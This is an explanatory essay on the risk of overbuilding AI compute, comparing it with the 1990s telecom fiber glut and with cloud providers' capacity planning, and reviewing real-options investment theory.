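According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, Dylan Patel argued in July that the compute shortage would never end, because each new model can do so many more useful tasks that demand outgrows supply. He also said that the work per watt from a model of a given quality grows about 40-fold a year. Google's token use has grown only about 18-fold a year, so Google would have needed less power each year if its customers had stayed with models of the same quality. Patel's argument therefore depends on customers still wanting better models that use more compute. If many of them decide that last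 year's model is good enough, efficiency gains could quickly turn a shortage into a surplus.

### A shortage now and a surplus later

MacCarthy and Morgan Stanley could both be right, since a surplus can develop while demand is still growing if capacity grows faster.

Suppose the world has 50 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2026 and demand for 55. It then adds 50 gigawatts in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, and 70 in 2028.

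| Growth in demand | End of 2027, with 100 GW of capacity | End of 2028, with 170 GW of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% a year | 12 GW idle | 29 GW idle |
| 80% a year | 1 GW idle | 8 GW short |
| 100% a year | 10 GW short | 50 GW short |

Even with demand growing 60% a year, a 9% shortage becomes a 12% surplus within a year. If Gerstner is right and only 25 gigawatts open in 2027, the same growth leaves the industry 13 gigawatts short. Forecasters therefore need to know how many data centers will open on time, even if they are certain about demand.

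## What happened when telecom companies overestimated internet traffic?

The internet buildout of the 1990s, which MacCarthy cites as a precedent for an AI glut, also began with a shortage. In 1997 American carriers couldn't get equipment fast enough to keep up with internet traffic. More than 60 telecom companies filed for bankruptcy in the two years to October 2002, according to May's *A Revolution That Has Yet to Occur* (2002). Some of the largest had built long-distance networks for a rate of growth that internet traffic reached only in 1995 and 1996.

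### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. It credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest backbone providers (companies that carry internet traffic between cities). UUNET was a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom, which stood to gain if investors believed the estimate. In *off-topic*, a mailing-list discussion among network engineers, Andrew Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's citation to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the claim to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. A trade association found the same claim in a February 1997 WorldCom press release, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003).

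UUNET's claim that traffic doubled every 100 days implied growth by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, each year, which is an increase of about 1,150%. Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, concluded in *Internet growth* that US backbone traffic had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. Most carriers kept their traffic secret, so he had to rely partly on circumstantial evidence. But the consultancy RHK's higher estimate, growth of about 200% a year, was still far below 1,150%.

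| Years of growth | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5x | 2x | 6x |
| 2 | 158x | 4x | 39x |
| 3 | 1,980x | 8x | 247x |
| 4 | 24,800x | 16x | 1,550x |

A carrier that spent two years building a network for the growth rate UUNET claimed would have opened it with 39 times the capacity it needed. By comparison, Anthropic's demand in March 2026 was about 1.7 times what it had planned for.

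The Commerce Department's claim had once been nearly right. Odlyzko estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that US backbones carried 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 and 1,500 two years later, a 92-fold increase that amounts to doubling every 112 days. Traffic then grew to only 2,500–4,000 terabytes a month by December 1997, so the rapid growth had ended more than a year before the department described it.

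Anyone could have checked the claim against the speed of home modems. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. At that level, each of 500 million users would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could send no more than 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. The Commerce Department's report describes these modems on the page after UUNET's estimate.

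### What the engineers knew

Odlyzko found that nearly all the growth claims UUNET's executives made from 1998 to 2000 seemed to be about the capacity of its network, not its traffic. O'Dell's slides from May 2000 show capacity growing about sevenfold a year, and at the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. Investors who mistook the capacity figure for demand would have thought UUNET was barely keeping up, when it was adding capacity about four times as fast as its traffic grew. But in September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, was still claiming that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

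In the same mailing-list discussion, Odlyzko summarized what other engineers had told him. By the late 1990s, experienced engineers at large networks were sure the claim was false, because they could see how much traffic the networks exchanged. Few said so publicly. Some didn't want to criticize a colleague in a small profession, and others found the claim useful when asking their managers for money. Genuity, a backbone provider, feared that if it published its own slower growth, people would think it was losing customers.

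Managers at AT&T's internet division were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic grew about fourfold, so they believed they were losing market share. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko showed them that internet traffic was only doubling each year, which meant that AT&T's share was also doubling. AT&T had a reason to overbuild because it overestimated how much its rivals were selling, whereas a firm with competition neglect overbuilds because it gives too little thought to its rivals.

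Shortages also made it harder to see that growth had slowed. Carriers ran out of equipment and local links in 1997, so they could reasonably suspect that demand was still growing much faster than traffic. SWITCH, Switzerland's academic network, tested this in effect when it tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States in December 1998. Traffic growth sped up briefly and then returned to its usual rate. Over almost five years, traffic on the link grew 88% a year while capacity grew 165% a year. The link showed little sign of hidden demand, though Swiss universities may not have behaved like American households.

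### More data through each fiber

Carriers made a second mistake, according to Odlyzko, when they applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Phone calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, and private data lines used the other 45% and grew 40% a year. If the internet doubled annually and the other rates held, total demand after four years would be

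0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its starting level. Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth by the end of 2001 is also about fourfold. Carriers increased the miles of long-distance fiber about fivefold over the same period, which on its own would have left only a modest surplus.

But engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fiber. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colors of laser light down the same strand of glass, each carrying its own stream of data, and separates them at the other end. A fiber with 80 colors, each carrying 10 billion bits per second, can carry 800 billion. According to Laser Focus World, Odlyzko estimated that all US internet backbone traffic averaged about 300 billion bits per second in late 2002, less than half of what one such fiber could carry.

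Odlyzko estimates that these advances raised the capacity of each fiber 100-fold between 1997 and 2001. With five times as much fiber, the network's potential capacity rose 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold. Even if the network had been full in 1997, carriers would have needed less than 1% of its potential capacity in 2001.

At UUNET's growth rate, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have left carriers short by a factor of five. James Crowe, head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that the supply of fiber could not meet demand in the next few years. His conclusion would have been sound if traffic had been doubling every three or four months, as he said it was.

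### How much capacity was idle

Estimates of how much capacity carriers were using varied widely. BusinessWeek reported in October 2002 that only 1–2% of potential long-distance capacity in North America and Europe was in use, but that networks already in operation were running at 35% of capacity. The Senate Commerce Committee reprinted the report in *Government Role in Promoting the Future of the Telecommunications Industry* (2006).

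The lower figure includes "dark" fiber, which has no equipment attached to send light through it. Digging a trench costs much more than putting extra fiber in it, so carriers sensibly laid cables with as many as 432 strands and left most of them dark. The share of fiber that was dark is therefore much larger than the share of money wasted. Carriers also kept backup capacity and usually expanded a route once it was 70–75% full, so at 35%, the working networks were about half as full as their owners wanted.

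An even more widely quoted figure came from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which estimated in March 2001 that carriers used 3% of US capacity on average. Its estimate for 2002 was 10.7%, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year, which can't explain that increase even if carriers added no capacity, so Merrill Lynch probably changed its method. The 3% figure also left out backup capacity, which one of the analysts behind the estimate put at about 40% of a typical network, according to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts*.

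Some consultants denied that there was a general glut. TeleChoice found 63% of the routes between major cities at or near capacity, according to eWeek's *study fiber glut running out fast*. But *Is Fiber Glut Real?* reports that TeleChoice objected to counting dark fiber. A route could be nearly full by that measure and still have plenty of dark fiber, which its owner could put into service without digging. The article also reports that TeleChoice's top telecom client was Williams Communications, a carrier that went bankrupt in April 2002.

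The price of a fast business connection between New York and London fell 95% in three years, to $6,000 a month, and the price of one between Los Angeles and New York halved in a year, to $13,000. The New York–London price fell by an average of 63% a year, three times the rate at which H100 contract prices fell between early 2023 and October 2025. BusinessWeek found carriers selling below cost.

### Too few fast connections to homes

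Long-distance cables were of little use to households that weren't connected to them. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that 95% of the cable was dark, or unused, and that much of it lay only yards from the homes and businesses it was meant to serve. The owners had spent $1 million or more a mile and run out of money before they could connect customers. In a 1998 Commerce Department comparison, a three-and-a-half-minute video took 46 minutes to download on the usual home modem and eight seconds on the fastest cable modem.

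Long-distance transport was also a small part of the market. Odlyzko estimated in 2002 that American organizations were spending about $15 billion a year on internet connections, while carrying all US backbone traffic cost only about $2 billion. A household with broadband would have added around $3 a month in backbone costs. So carriers had built most heavily where there was least to earn. An AI firm could make a similar mistake by buying chips it doesn't have the electricity to run.

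More local lines still might not have filled the long-distance networks quickly, because many households that could already buy a fast connection did not yet have much reason to. Senator Ernest Hollings said in October 2002 that broadband was available to 80% of Americans. A week later, the economist Barry Nalebuff told the Federal Communications Commission that broadband lacked an application that everyone felt they needed. The closest thing had been Napster, an illegal music-sharing service.

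### The crash

Telecom companies had traditionally put about 20% of their revenue into new equipment and networks. In the United States, that share peaked in the high 30s, according to Rob Gensler, a fund manager who testified at the FCC's *En Banc Hearing* (2002). Funds that buy risky, high-interest bonds had been putting more than 30% of their new money into telecom. When investors stopped paying for growth, the industry cut its capital spending by 15% in 2001 and about 30% in 2002, or 40% in total.

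TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko telling The Economist that the unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Investors lost far more, with American telecom shares losing about $2 trillion in value. By Gensler's figures, the average telecom fund lost about 80% in three years. The industry also shed half a million jobs.

The $2 trillion was a fall in market value from share prices that had assumed years of rapid growth, and most of it had never been spent on building networks. Some of the loss came from businesses other than long-distance fiber. Sidak notes in *Why Did the U.S. Telecommunications Industry Collapse?* that wireless carriers and equipment makers lost three-quarters of a trillion dollars between January 2001 and June 2002.

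UUNET's claim was only one cause of the overbuilding. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, reported that belief in such fast growth led more than a dozen companies to build. But Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom and bust make sense only in light of new technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the market to newcomers, and some of them would probably have built too much even if they had known Odlyzko's numbers.

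Odlyzko notes in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecom services was still rising during the crash. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel suffered most because their sales depended on how much capacity carriers were adding to their networks. Suppliers of chip-making equipment worry about the same weakness today.

### Who got the networks, and who gained

BusinessWeek expected American carriers to recover in 2004, or after 2006 if the economy stayed weak. With traffic growing 85% a year, it thought the spare capacity in working networks would last about two years. The surplus of unused "dark" fiber lasted much longer. A new transatlantic cable, Apollo, was about to add 30% more capacity than all the existing transatlantic cables had in use. It opened in 2003, and the next cable built for that market, Hibernia Express, did not open until 2015. Over those years,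 better equipment kept raising the capacity of the older cables.

Much of the fiber laid around 2000 may never have carried any data, because better fiber came on the market before it was needed. But the trenches kept their value, because carriers had often buried four conduits and put fiber in only one, so they could later pull new fiber through the empty ones without digging again.

Buyers with cash got networks cheaply. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing in 2003. Global Crossing had entered bankruptcy with about $12 billion of liabilities and expected to leave it with $200 million of debt. In 2004, the Indian carrier VSNL agreed to buy Tyco's undersea network for $130 million, a small fraction of what it had cost to build.

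These sales hurt carriers that had avoided bankruptcy. The networks kept running, and their new owners could charge less because they did not have to repay the original debt. Global Crossing's chief executive, John Legere, called himself "a low-cost share taker". The lower prices helped customers and companies whose services moved a lot of data. YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix, which began streaming films in 2007, would both have had a harder time if long-distance capacity had still been scarce.

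### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Long-distance fiber | AI compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of demand | Claimed traffic growth of 12.5x a year, against an actual 2x | Revenue: Anthropic's rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion a quarter during 2026 |
| Efficiency gains | Capacity per fiber grew about 3x a year | Work per watt at a given model quality grows about 40x a year, by Dylan Patel's estimate |
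| Life of the assets | Decades for cables, less for the electronics | A few years for chips, decades for buildings and power |
| Financing | Risky bonds, especially for newcomers | Profits of the largest firms, plus growing debt and long leases |
| Idle capacity | 98–99% of potential capacity in 2002 | Mostly sold out in 2026 |

The best argument against the analogy is that AI customers are paying for the capacity and have bid up its price. Telecom carriers relied on claims about traffic growth, and the price of long-distance capacity was collapsing by the time they finished building. Rents for AI chips, by contrast, rose for most of 2026 and remain well above cost.

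Real demand can still slow abruptly. US internet traffic grew 92-fold in the two years to December 1996, then roughly doubled the following year. Google's token use has grown about 18-fold a year, faster than even UUNET claimed for internet traffic. But Google reports that figure itself, and it can rise because models write more text per answer, even if customers pay no more. A company that ordered chips in proportion to tokens would risk repeating the carriers' mistake. Revenue is a safer guide, and Anthropic's is already growing more slowly.

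Reported revenue can mislead too. Global Crossing and Qwest swapped network capacity with other carriers and counted the swaps as sales. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it compute, so some of their cloud revenue may be money they invested. Unlike the swaps, these deals supply compute that Anthropic uses to serve paying customers.

Efficiency gains could produce a surplus of AI compute much as they did with fiber, when better lasers let carriers send more data through cables they had already buried. Better software similarly lets AI firms serve more customers with chips they already own. Whether this leads to a surplus depends on how much more customers use when the price falls. SWITCH's traffic barely responded to extra capacity, but AI firms have so far put much of their savings into larger models and longer tasks, which customers have wanted.

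The 98–99% of fiber capacity that went unused can't be compared directly with a share of idle chips, because extra strands of glass were cheap, while every extra chip costs full price. At $50–60 billion a gigawatt, the money that Odlyzko estimates was spent on unnecessary telecom networks would buy about four gigawatts of AI data centers, or roughly seven after adjusting for inflation. If a seventh of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027 were never used, more money would be wasted than in the fiber boom.

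The current shortage of AI compute is only weak evidence against the comparison with telecom. Carriers were also short of capacity in 1997, and the glut appeared about four years later. AI firms in 2026 may be closer to where carriers were in 1997 than in 2002, because much of the capacity they have ordered is not yet running.

The difference in asset life affects owners and lenders more than it affects the chance of a glut. Owners could leave fiber unused for years and still sell it later, though not always at a profit. Operators shut down the first transatlantic fiber cable in 2002, after 14 years, because its total capacity was tiny compared with what a newer cable could carry on a single color of light. Chips lose value much faster, so a surplus should clear sooner, but a buyer who gets them in a bankruptcy will have less time to profit. Data center buildings and grid connections are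 more like the empty conduits, because a later owner can fill them with better equipment.

The telecom companies went bankrupt because they had borrowed too much. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which account for much of the AI buildout, are in a stronger position because they have large profits from other businesses. But the $750 billion they were spending in 2026 was nearly half of their 2025 revenue of roughly $1.6 trillion, while American telecom spending peaked in the high 30s as a percentage of revenue. Neoclouds and AI labs look more like the carriers that failed, because they have committed to years of payments that depend on revenue they don't yet have. Internet traffic doubled in 2001 and grew 85% in 2002 while those carriers were going bankrupt, so fast growth in the use of AI would not necessarily save a company that had borrowed in expectation of even faster growth.

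## How have cloud companies handled the same problem?

Cloud companies also have to build before they know what customers will buy. Their growth slowed sharply in 2022 and 2023, but none of the large ones came close to failing as the telecom carriers had. They had more money than the carriers, and uncertain demand also does them less harm because many customers share the same machines, servers arrive in small batches, and software can quickly reassign a machine to another customer.

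### Many customers sharing one pool

Suppose a cloud company has 100 customers whose demand averages one megawatt each, with a standard deviation of half a megawatt. If each customer's demand varies independently, many of the changes cancel out, so the standard deviation of total demand is only 50% / √100, or 5%, of its average. If each customer bought enough machines to meet its own demand 99% of the time, they would need about 216 megawatts in total. If they shared machines, they could meet their combined demand 99% of the time with about 112 megawatts.

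Pooling works less well when a few customers are very large or when everyone's demand rises together. If customer *i* accounts for a share *w*ᵢ of average demand, any two customers' demands have a correlation of *ρ*, and each customer's own relative variation is *v*, the total varies by

*v* × √((1 − *ρ*) × Σ*w*ᵢ² + *ρ*).

The table applies this to the same 100 megawatts of average demand, assuming that demand follows a bell curve.

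| Customers | Variation in total demand | Capacity needed to meet demand 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 equal customers, unrelated demand | 5% | 112 MW |
| Three AI labs use 60% and 97 others share the rest, unrelated demand | 17% | 141 MW |
| 100 equal customers, correlation of 0.2 | 23% | 153 MW |
| Three AI labs use 60%, correlation of 0.2 | 27% | 163 MW |

With three big labs among its customers, the company is about as exposed as if it had eight equal customers. If the correlation between customers' demand is 0.2, total demand would still vary by 22% even with a million small customers.

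Some cloud companies now have very large AI customers. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog, the money customers have contracted to pay later. Take-or-pay contracts move the risk of weak demand to the AI lab. But the cloud company still loses money if the lab can't pay, which is most likely when AI demand is weak and the machines are hard to rent to anyone else.

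Pooling also affects where a cloud company should put new customers. *Efficient Capacity Provisioning for Firms with Multiple Locations* (Hummel and Schwarz, 2022) showed that it is cheaper to steer them toward large regions. Microsoft, which divides Azure's machines among dozens of regions, had considered steering its own teams toward the regions with the most unused capacity. Those are the small regions, which have more idle machines because their demand is less predictable, and a new customer adds more uncertainty there than in a large region. If customers' demands are unrelated, a new customer causes about 40% more failed requests in a region half the size.

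Azure's prices fit this theory. In March 2020, average prices for six types of virtual machine (a share of a server rented as if it were a whole computer) were 10–20% higher in the smallest third of regions than in the largest third. But large regions may have other cost advantages.

Hummel and Schwarz also considered work that can run in any region and be placed after the company has seen everyone else's demand. A small amount of this work needs almost no extra capacity, because some region nearly always has room. If three regions each have an independent 1% chance of running out of room, it needs only 0.03% as much extra capacity as work tied to one region. This advantage disappears if all the regions run out at the same time.

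### Small batches

A cloud company with space in its buildings can add servers a few rows at a time and adjust its next order based on recent sales. Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, was growing 37% a year in the first quarter of 2022, but grew only 16% over the following year. If a company with the same growth had bought a full year of servers at the 37% pace, it would have ended the year with 15% of its capacity idle. If it had ordered one quarter ahead, based each time on actual demand, only about 4% would have been idle, even if it had kept forecasting 37% growth.

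The company can then reassign the servers through software, though it rarely moves the hardware itself. It can also earn some revenue when demand is low by renting spare machines cheaply to customers who agree to give them up when someone else needs them.

### The 2020 surge

Before the pandemic, Azure kept spare capacity in each region and more hardware in warehouses, ready to ship, according to Microsoft's *Update #3* (2020). This worked well when demand surged in one region, such as after a natural disaster. In March 2020, use of Microsoft's video-meeting service, Teams, soared in Asia and then in Europe. Daily time in Teams meetings tripled in two weeks to 2.7 billion minutes, and in April it reached 4.1 billion.

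Microsoft did not know how large the surge would become, so it restricted free offers and limited what new subscribers could use. Existing customers kept their quotas. But it acknowledged that the success rate of requests for some types of machine had fallen below the usual 99.99% in seven regions, four of them in Europe.

Even Microsoft's first public description of the surge was badly wrong. It announced a 775% increase in its cloud services in regions under lockdown, and CRN's *Microsoft Sees Nearly 9X Spike In Azure In Social-Distancing Areas* reported this as a nearly ninefold spike in Azure. Two days after the announcement, Microsoft (2020) corrected it to say that the 775% was the one-month growth in people using Teams for calls and meetings in Italy. Anyone who had ordered servers based on the original announcement would have bought far too many.

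Microsoft could not rely on new servers alone, because the pandemic had also disrupted factories in China and Southeast Asia. The company said it moved Xbox games out of busy data centers in the UK and Asia and spread Teams over more regions within a week, a job that could easily have taken months. Engineers spent a weekend rewriting the code that processes video streams, which made it ten times more efficient. Data center staff installed servers around the clock. By late April, Microsoft expected to clear its backlog of capacity requests in almost all regions within a few weeks.

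Azure's restrictions eased much faster than the AI shortage of 2026 has, partly because Azure already had buildings and power for the new servers. Anthropic got similarly quick relief only by renting a finished data center from SpaceX. Microsoft also changed its forecasting models to allow for demand rising everywhere at once, which is when pooling helps least.

### The 2022–2023 slowdown

In July 2022, The Information reported that more than two dozen Azure data centers still had limited server capacity. But customers who had expanded quickly during the pandemic were starting to cut their spending by switching off machines they didn't need and moving work to cheaper ones. Most cloud revenue came from customers who paid only for what they used, so these cuts quickly slowed the cloud companies' sales growth.

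AWS's annual growth fell from 37% in the first quarter of 2022 to 12% in the second quarter of 2023. Azure's fell from 49% to 27% over the same period, after adjusting for exchange rates. AWS's operating margin dropped from 35% to 24% in the first year of the slowdown, partly because of higher energy and staff costs. But it still made an operating profit of $24.6 billion in 2023, slightly more than in 2022, so the slowdown did not threaten its survival.

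Companies responded differently to the slowdown. Microsoft kept increasing its capital spending. Amazon cut its capital spending from about $59 billion in 2022 to $48 billion in 2023, mainly by spending less on warehouses and transport. Meta, which builds data centers for its own services, planned in October 2022 to spend $34–39 billion in 2023 but spent about $28 billion. Part of the cut came from redesigning its data centers for AI. In 2024 it spent $39 billion.

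Companies also decided to keep their servers longer. The table shows how much each change reduced costs in its first year. Most of the reduction came from spreading the servers' purchase price over more years.

| Company | Expected server life | Start of change | First-year reduction in costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | From 4 years to 5 | January 2022 | $3.6 billion |
| Microsoft | From 4 years to 6 | July 2022 | $3.7 billion |
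| Google | From 4 years to 6 | January 2023 | $3.9 billion |

These savings made profits look better during the slowdown, but they don't show that the companies had too many servers. Amazon announced its change before most of the slowdown and had already extended server lives once, in 2020.

Keeping servers longer does make it easier to adjust capacity. Suppose a company keeps each server for four years and replaces a quarter of them each year. If it decides to keep them for six years instead, none will need replacing for two years. If demand is flat, it can stop buying servers during that time. If demand is rising, it can keep buying at the same rate, and its fleet will be 50% larger after the two years.

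The cloud companies were also lucky. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year AI firms wanted all the computing power they could get. Most ordinary cloud servers couldn't run large AI models well, but some of the buildings and electricity supplies could serve new AI machines. Without that demand, the slowdown might have lasted longer and led to deeper cuts.

### A parallel outside cloud: Amazon's warehouses

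Amazon's retail business had more trouble with excess capacity than AWS did. When shoppers moved online in 2020, Amazon ran short of warehouse space and roughly doubled its delivery network in two years. Online shopping then grew more slowly than it had during the lockdowns. In April 2022 Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told investors that the network had excess capacity. He estimated that this had added about $2 billion to first-quarter costs compared with a year earlier, when the network was unusually full.

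Amazon had taken this risk knowingly. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, later said that in early 2021 the company had to decide how much space it would need in 2022, and that it built for the high end of its forecasts to avoid letting down shoppers and sellers. The $2 billion was about 2% of Amazon's sales outside AWS that quarter, so the choice may have been sensible even though the forecast was too high.

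Amazon delayed or cancelled some new warehouses and tried to sublet others. Bloomberg reported in May 2022 that Amazon wanted to get rid of at least 10 million square feet of warehouse space. Amazon could also wait for demand to catch up, since its North American sales outside AWS grew 26% between 2021 and 2023. AI firms could also wait for demand to absorb a surplus, but their chips lose value much faster than warehouses do.

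### How planners decide

At Microsoft, the groups that run services such as storage and Office tell planners how many clusters (sets of servers installed together) they will need. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes how optimization software then assigns hardware to data centers, and how the planners oversee the result.

Crews have to prepare data center rows well before the servers arrive. *Efficient Cloud Server Deployment Under Demand Uncertainty* (Liu, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) studies how many rows to prepare when demand is uncertain. In its method, the planner first chooses which rows to prepare, then picks suppliers and schedules shipping and installation once demand is known. The software looks for the set of rows that gives the lowest cost over many possible levels of demand, assuming the planner responds as well as possible to each one. It accounts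 for delivery dates, hardware compatibility and how many servers crews can install in a day. A cautious company can also set it to give more weight to the worst outcomes.

The best number of rows depends on how much a missing row costs compared with an unused one, as in the newsvendor problem, so planners need more than a single forecast. Liu and colleagues tested their method on records of real Azure demand and found significant savings over planning from a single forecast.

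After the servers arrive, a company can still waste capacity by putting them in the wrong place. If two rows each have half the spare power that a new rack needs, neither can take the rack, even though the building has enough power for it. The company also has to leave enough spare power for the racks to keep running if one power supply fails. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Microsoft has used since March 2022. Whenever new racks arrive, the software simulates the requests that might follow and chooses positions that leave room for them.

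The software reduced wasted power by an estimated 1–3 percentage points. Baxi and colleagues compared data centers that used it more with those that used it less, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the gain. On a gigawatt site, the same improvement would free 10–30 megawatts. A site full of identical AI racks would probably gain less, because engineers can design the whole layout in advance.

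Zhou and colleagues studied a company launching an AI product on rented capacity. At each review, the company decides how much capacity to add now and whether to keep paying for the ability to expand quickly later, for example by reserving cloud capacity or keeping engineers on standby. Their method simulates many possible paths of demand to compare the cost of keeping that ability with the cost of giving it up, then selects the cheaper option.

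Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated product launches and on about two months of requests to OpenAI models running on Azure.

| Alternative policy | Saving in simulated launches | Saving on Azure requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy all capacity before launch | 65% | 33% |
| Always pay to be able to expand quickly | 7.9% | 3.2% |

Most of the saving came from the ability to respond after launch, and much less from knowing when to stop paying for that ability. Better forecasts would have helped far more. On the Azure requests, a company that knew future demand exactly would have spent 58% less than one using the new method. These savings depend on the costs that Zhou and colleagues assumed. The tests also assumed that new capacity is ready before the next review, which in the Azure test came a day later. This may be realistic for a company renting chips that a cloud company already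 has, but a new data center takes years to build.

### What carries over to gigawatt AI sites

AI firms can copy the cloud companies' planning methods fairly easily. They can use software to plan for many possible levels of demand, whether they are preparing rows or whole buildings. In both cases, they can also prepare the slow parts first and order chips later. But mistakes cost far more at an AI site, because an unneeded row is cheap, while a gigawatt data center costs $15–25 billion excluding Nvidia's equipment.

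Keeping spare hardware in warehouses would be much harder to justify. Half a gigawatt of Nvidia's equipment costs about $17.5 billion. If it lost value as fast as H100 contract rents fell before late 2025, about 21% a year, storing it for a year would cost about $3.7 billion. A firm with enough power would do better to install the chips and use them for research until customers need them.

Moving work between sites is still useful for AI, but less so than for ordinary cloud services. A firm can send jobs that can wait, such as processing a batch of documents overnight, to whichever site has room. Large training runs are harder to place because they need many chips together. And if demand for a popular new model fills every site at once, the firm has nowhere to send the extra work.

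Developers can build a gigawatt campus one hall at a time, which limits how many chips they must buy at once. They have less freedom with the power supply, because a utility may have to build a new line or substation for the whole site and may require years of minimum payments. Buying chips in small batches therefore reduces the risk of later chip purchases but not of the initial power commitment.

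A company that builds for one AI lab also loses most of the benefit of pooling. It can recover some of it by limiting each lab's share of its capacity, or by designing sites that other customers could use. Before its 2025 pause, Microsoft did something like this when it declined to support more of OpenAI's training. Such limits mean turning away business during a shortage, which is hard to justify to investors when rivals will take it.

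## Can a firm wait, or buy the right to build later?

A firm that can't order a gigawatt data center in small batches can still put off part of the decision. It can wait until it knows more about demand, or pay a little now for the right to build later. Economists call such a right a real option, because the firm may use it but doesn't have to.

### The value of waiting

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why a firm should often turn down a project that looks profitable. If the firm can't get its money back after it builds, building also uses up the chance to wait for news and walk away if the news is bad. The project has to be worth enough to make up for that lost chance. In their basic model, the firm should invest only when the project's value reaches *β* / (*β* − 1) times its cost, where

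*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √(((*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*σ*²).

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures how much the project's value varies in a year, and *δ* is the share of that value the firm gives up by waiting a year. If *r* and *δ* are both 4% and *σ* is 20%, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If *σ* is 40% instead, it should wait until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost.

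AI firms probably give up far more than 4% by waiting, because rivals take their customers in the meantime. With *δ* at 30% and *σ* still at 40%, the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.3 times its cost. Uncertain demand alone therefore doesn't justify a long wait for an AI firm.

There is some evidence that firms wait. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when they faced more uncertainty. Waiting can cause a rush later. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modeled a firm that stops investing until it learns whether a tax will change, then carries out all its postponed projects in a temporary boom. If many AI firms waited for the same news about demand, they would all try to buy chips at once.

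### When building takes years

Dixit and Pindyck's basic model assumes that a project starts earning as soon as the firm invests. In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added a construction delay to an earlier model by Dixit. They found that more uncertainty can then make a firm invest sooner, because a firm that waits may miss a boom.

Suppose a plant takes three years to build and costs 50 a year to run. If its yearly revenue after three years is equally likely to be 60 or 40, the owner will either earn 10 or shut the plant and earn nothing, for an average of 5. If revenue is equally likely to be 90 or 10, the owner will earn 40 or nothing, for an average of 20. So greater uncertainty makes a plant under construction more valuable. A firm that waited to see revenue of 90 would need another three years to open, and the boom might be over by then. If building took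 only a month, the firm would lose little by waiting.

The example assumes the owner can shut the plant and stop paying. If the owner owed the 50 regardless, as under a take-or-pay contract, it would earn 40 or lose 40, and greater uncertainty would add no value. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that the usual advice to be more cautious under uncertainty fails if a project is reversible enough or growth is fast enough. AI compute is growing fast, but the largest contracts are very hard to reverse.

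The effect also depends on the delay. Maoz (2008) solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*. In the modified model, uncertainty reduced investment when the delay was short, but when the delay was long, some uncertainty increased investment and a lot reduced it.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a firm, such as an electric utility, that pays a penalty for unmet demand and a cost for idle plants. When construction took one year, more uncertainty made the firm wait longer and then build more. When it took eight years, more uncertainty made the firm build slightly sooner and build less, but uncertainty mattered much less overall. A later power-plant model, *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), found that construction time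 mattered far more than uncertainty. Each extra year of construction raised the firm's optimal capacity, counting plants on order, by about 300 megawatts, roughly a year's growth in demand.

A 300-megawatt addition is small for a utility with 10,000 megawatts of demand. An AI firm whose demand triples every year would need twice its present capacity on order to cover a one-year lead time, and eight times to cover two years. Most of its risk therefore comes from the growth rate it assumes.

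Bar-Ilan and colleagues also proved that the firm's next order should depend only on the sum of what it has built and what it has under construction. Players in Sterman's beer game broke this rule by largely ignoring the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

Competition is another reason not to wait. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) showed that the fear of a rival investing first can eliminate the value of waiting. If each firm's investment also affects the value of the other's, greater uncertainty can even lead firms to invest sooner.

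### A staged plan

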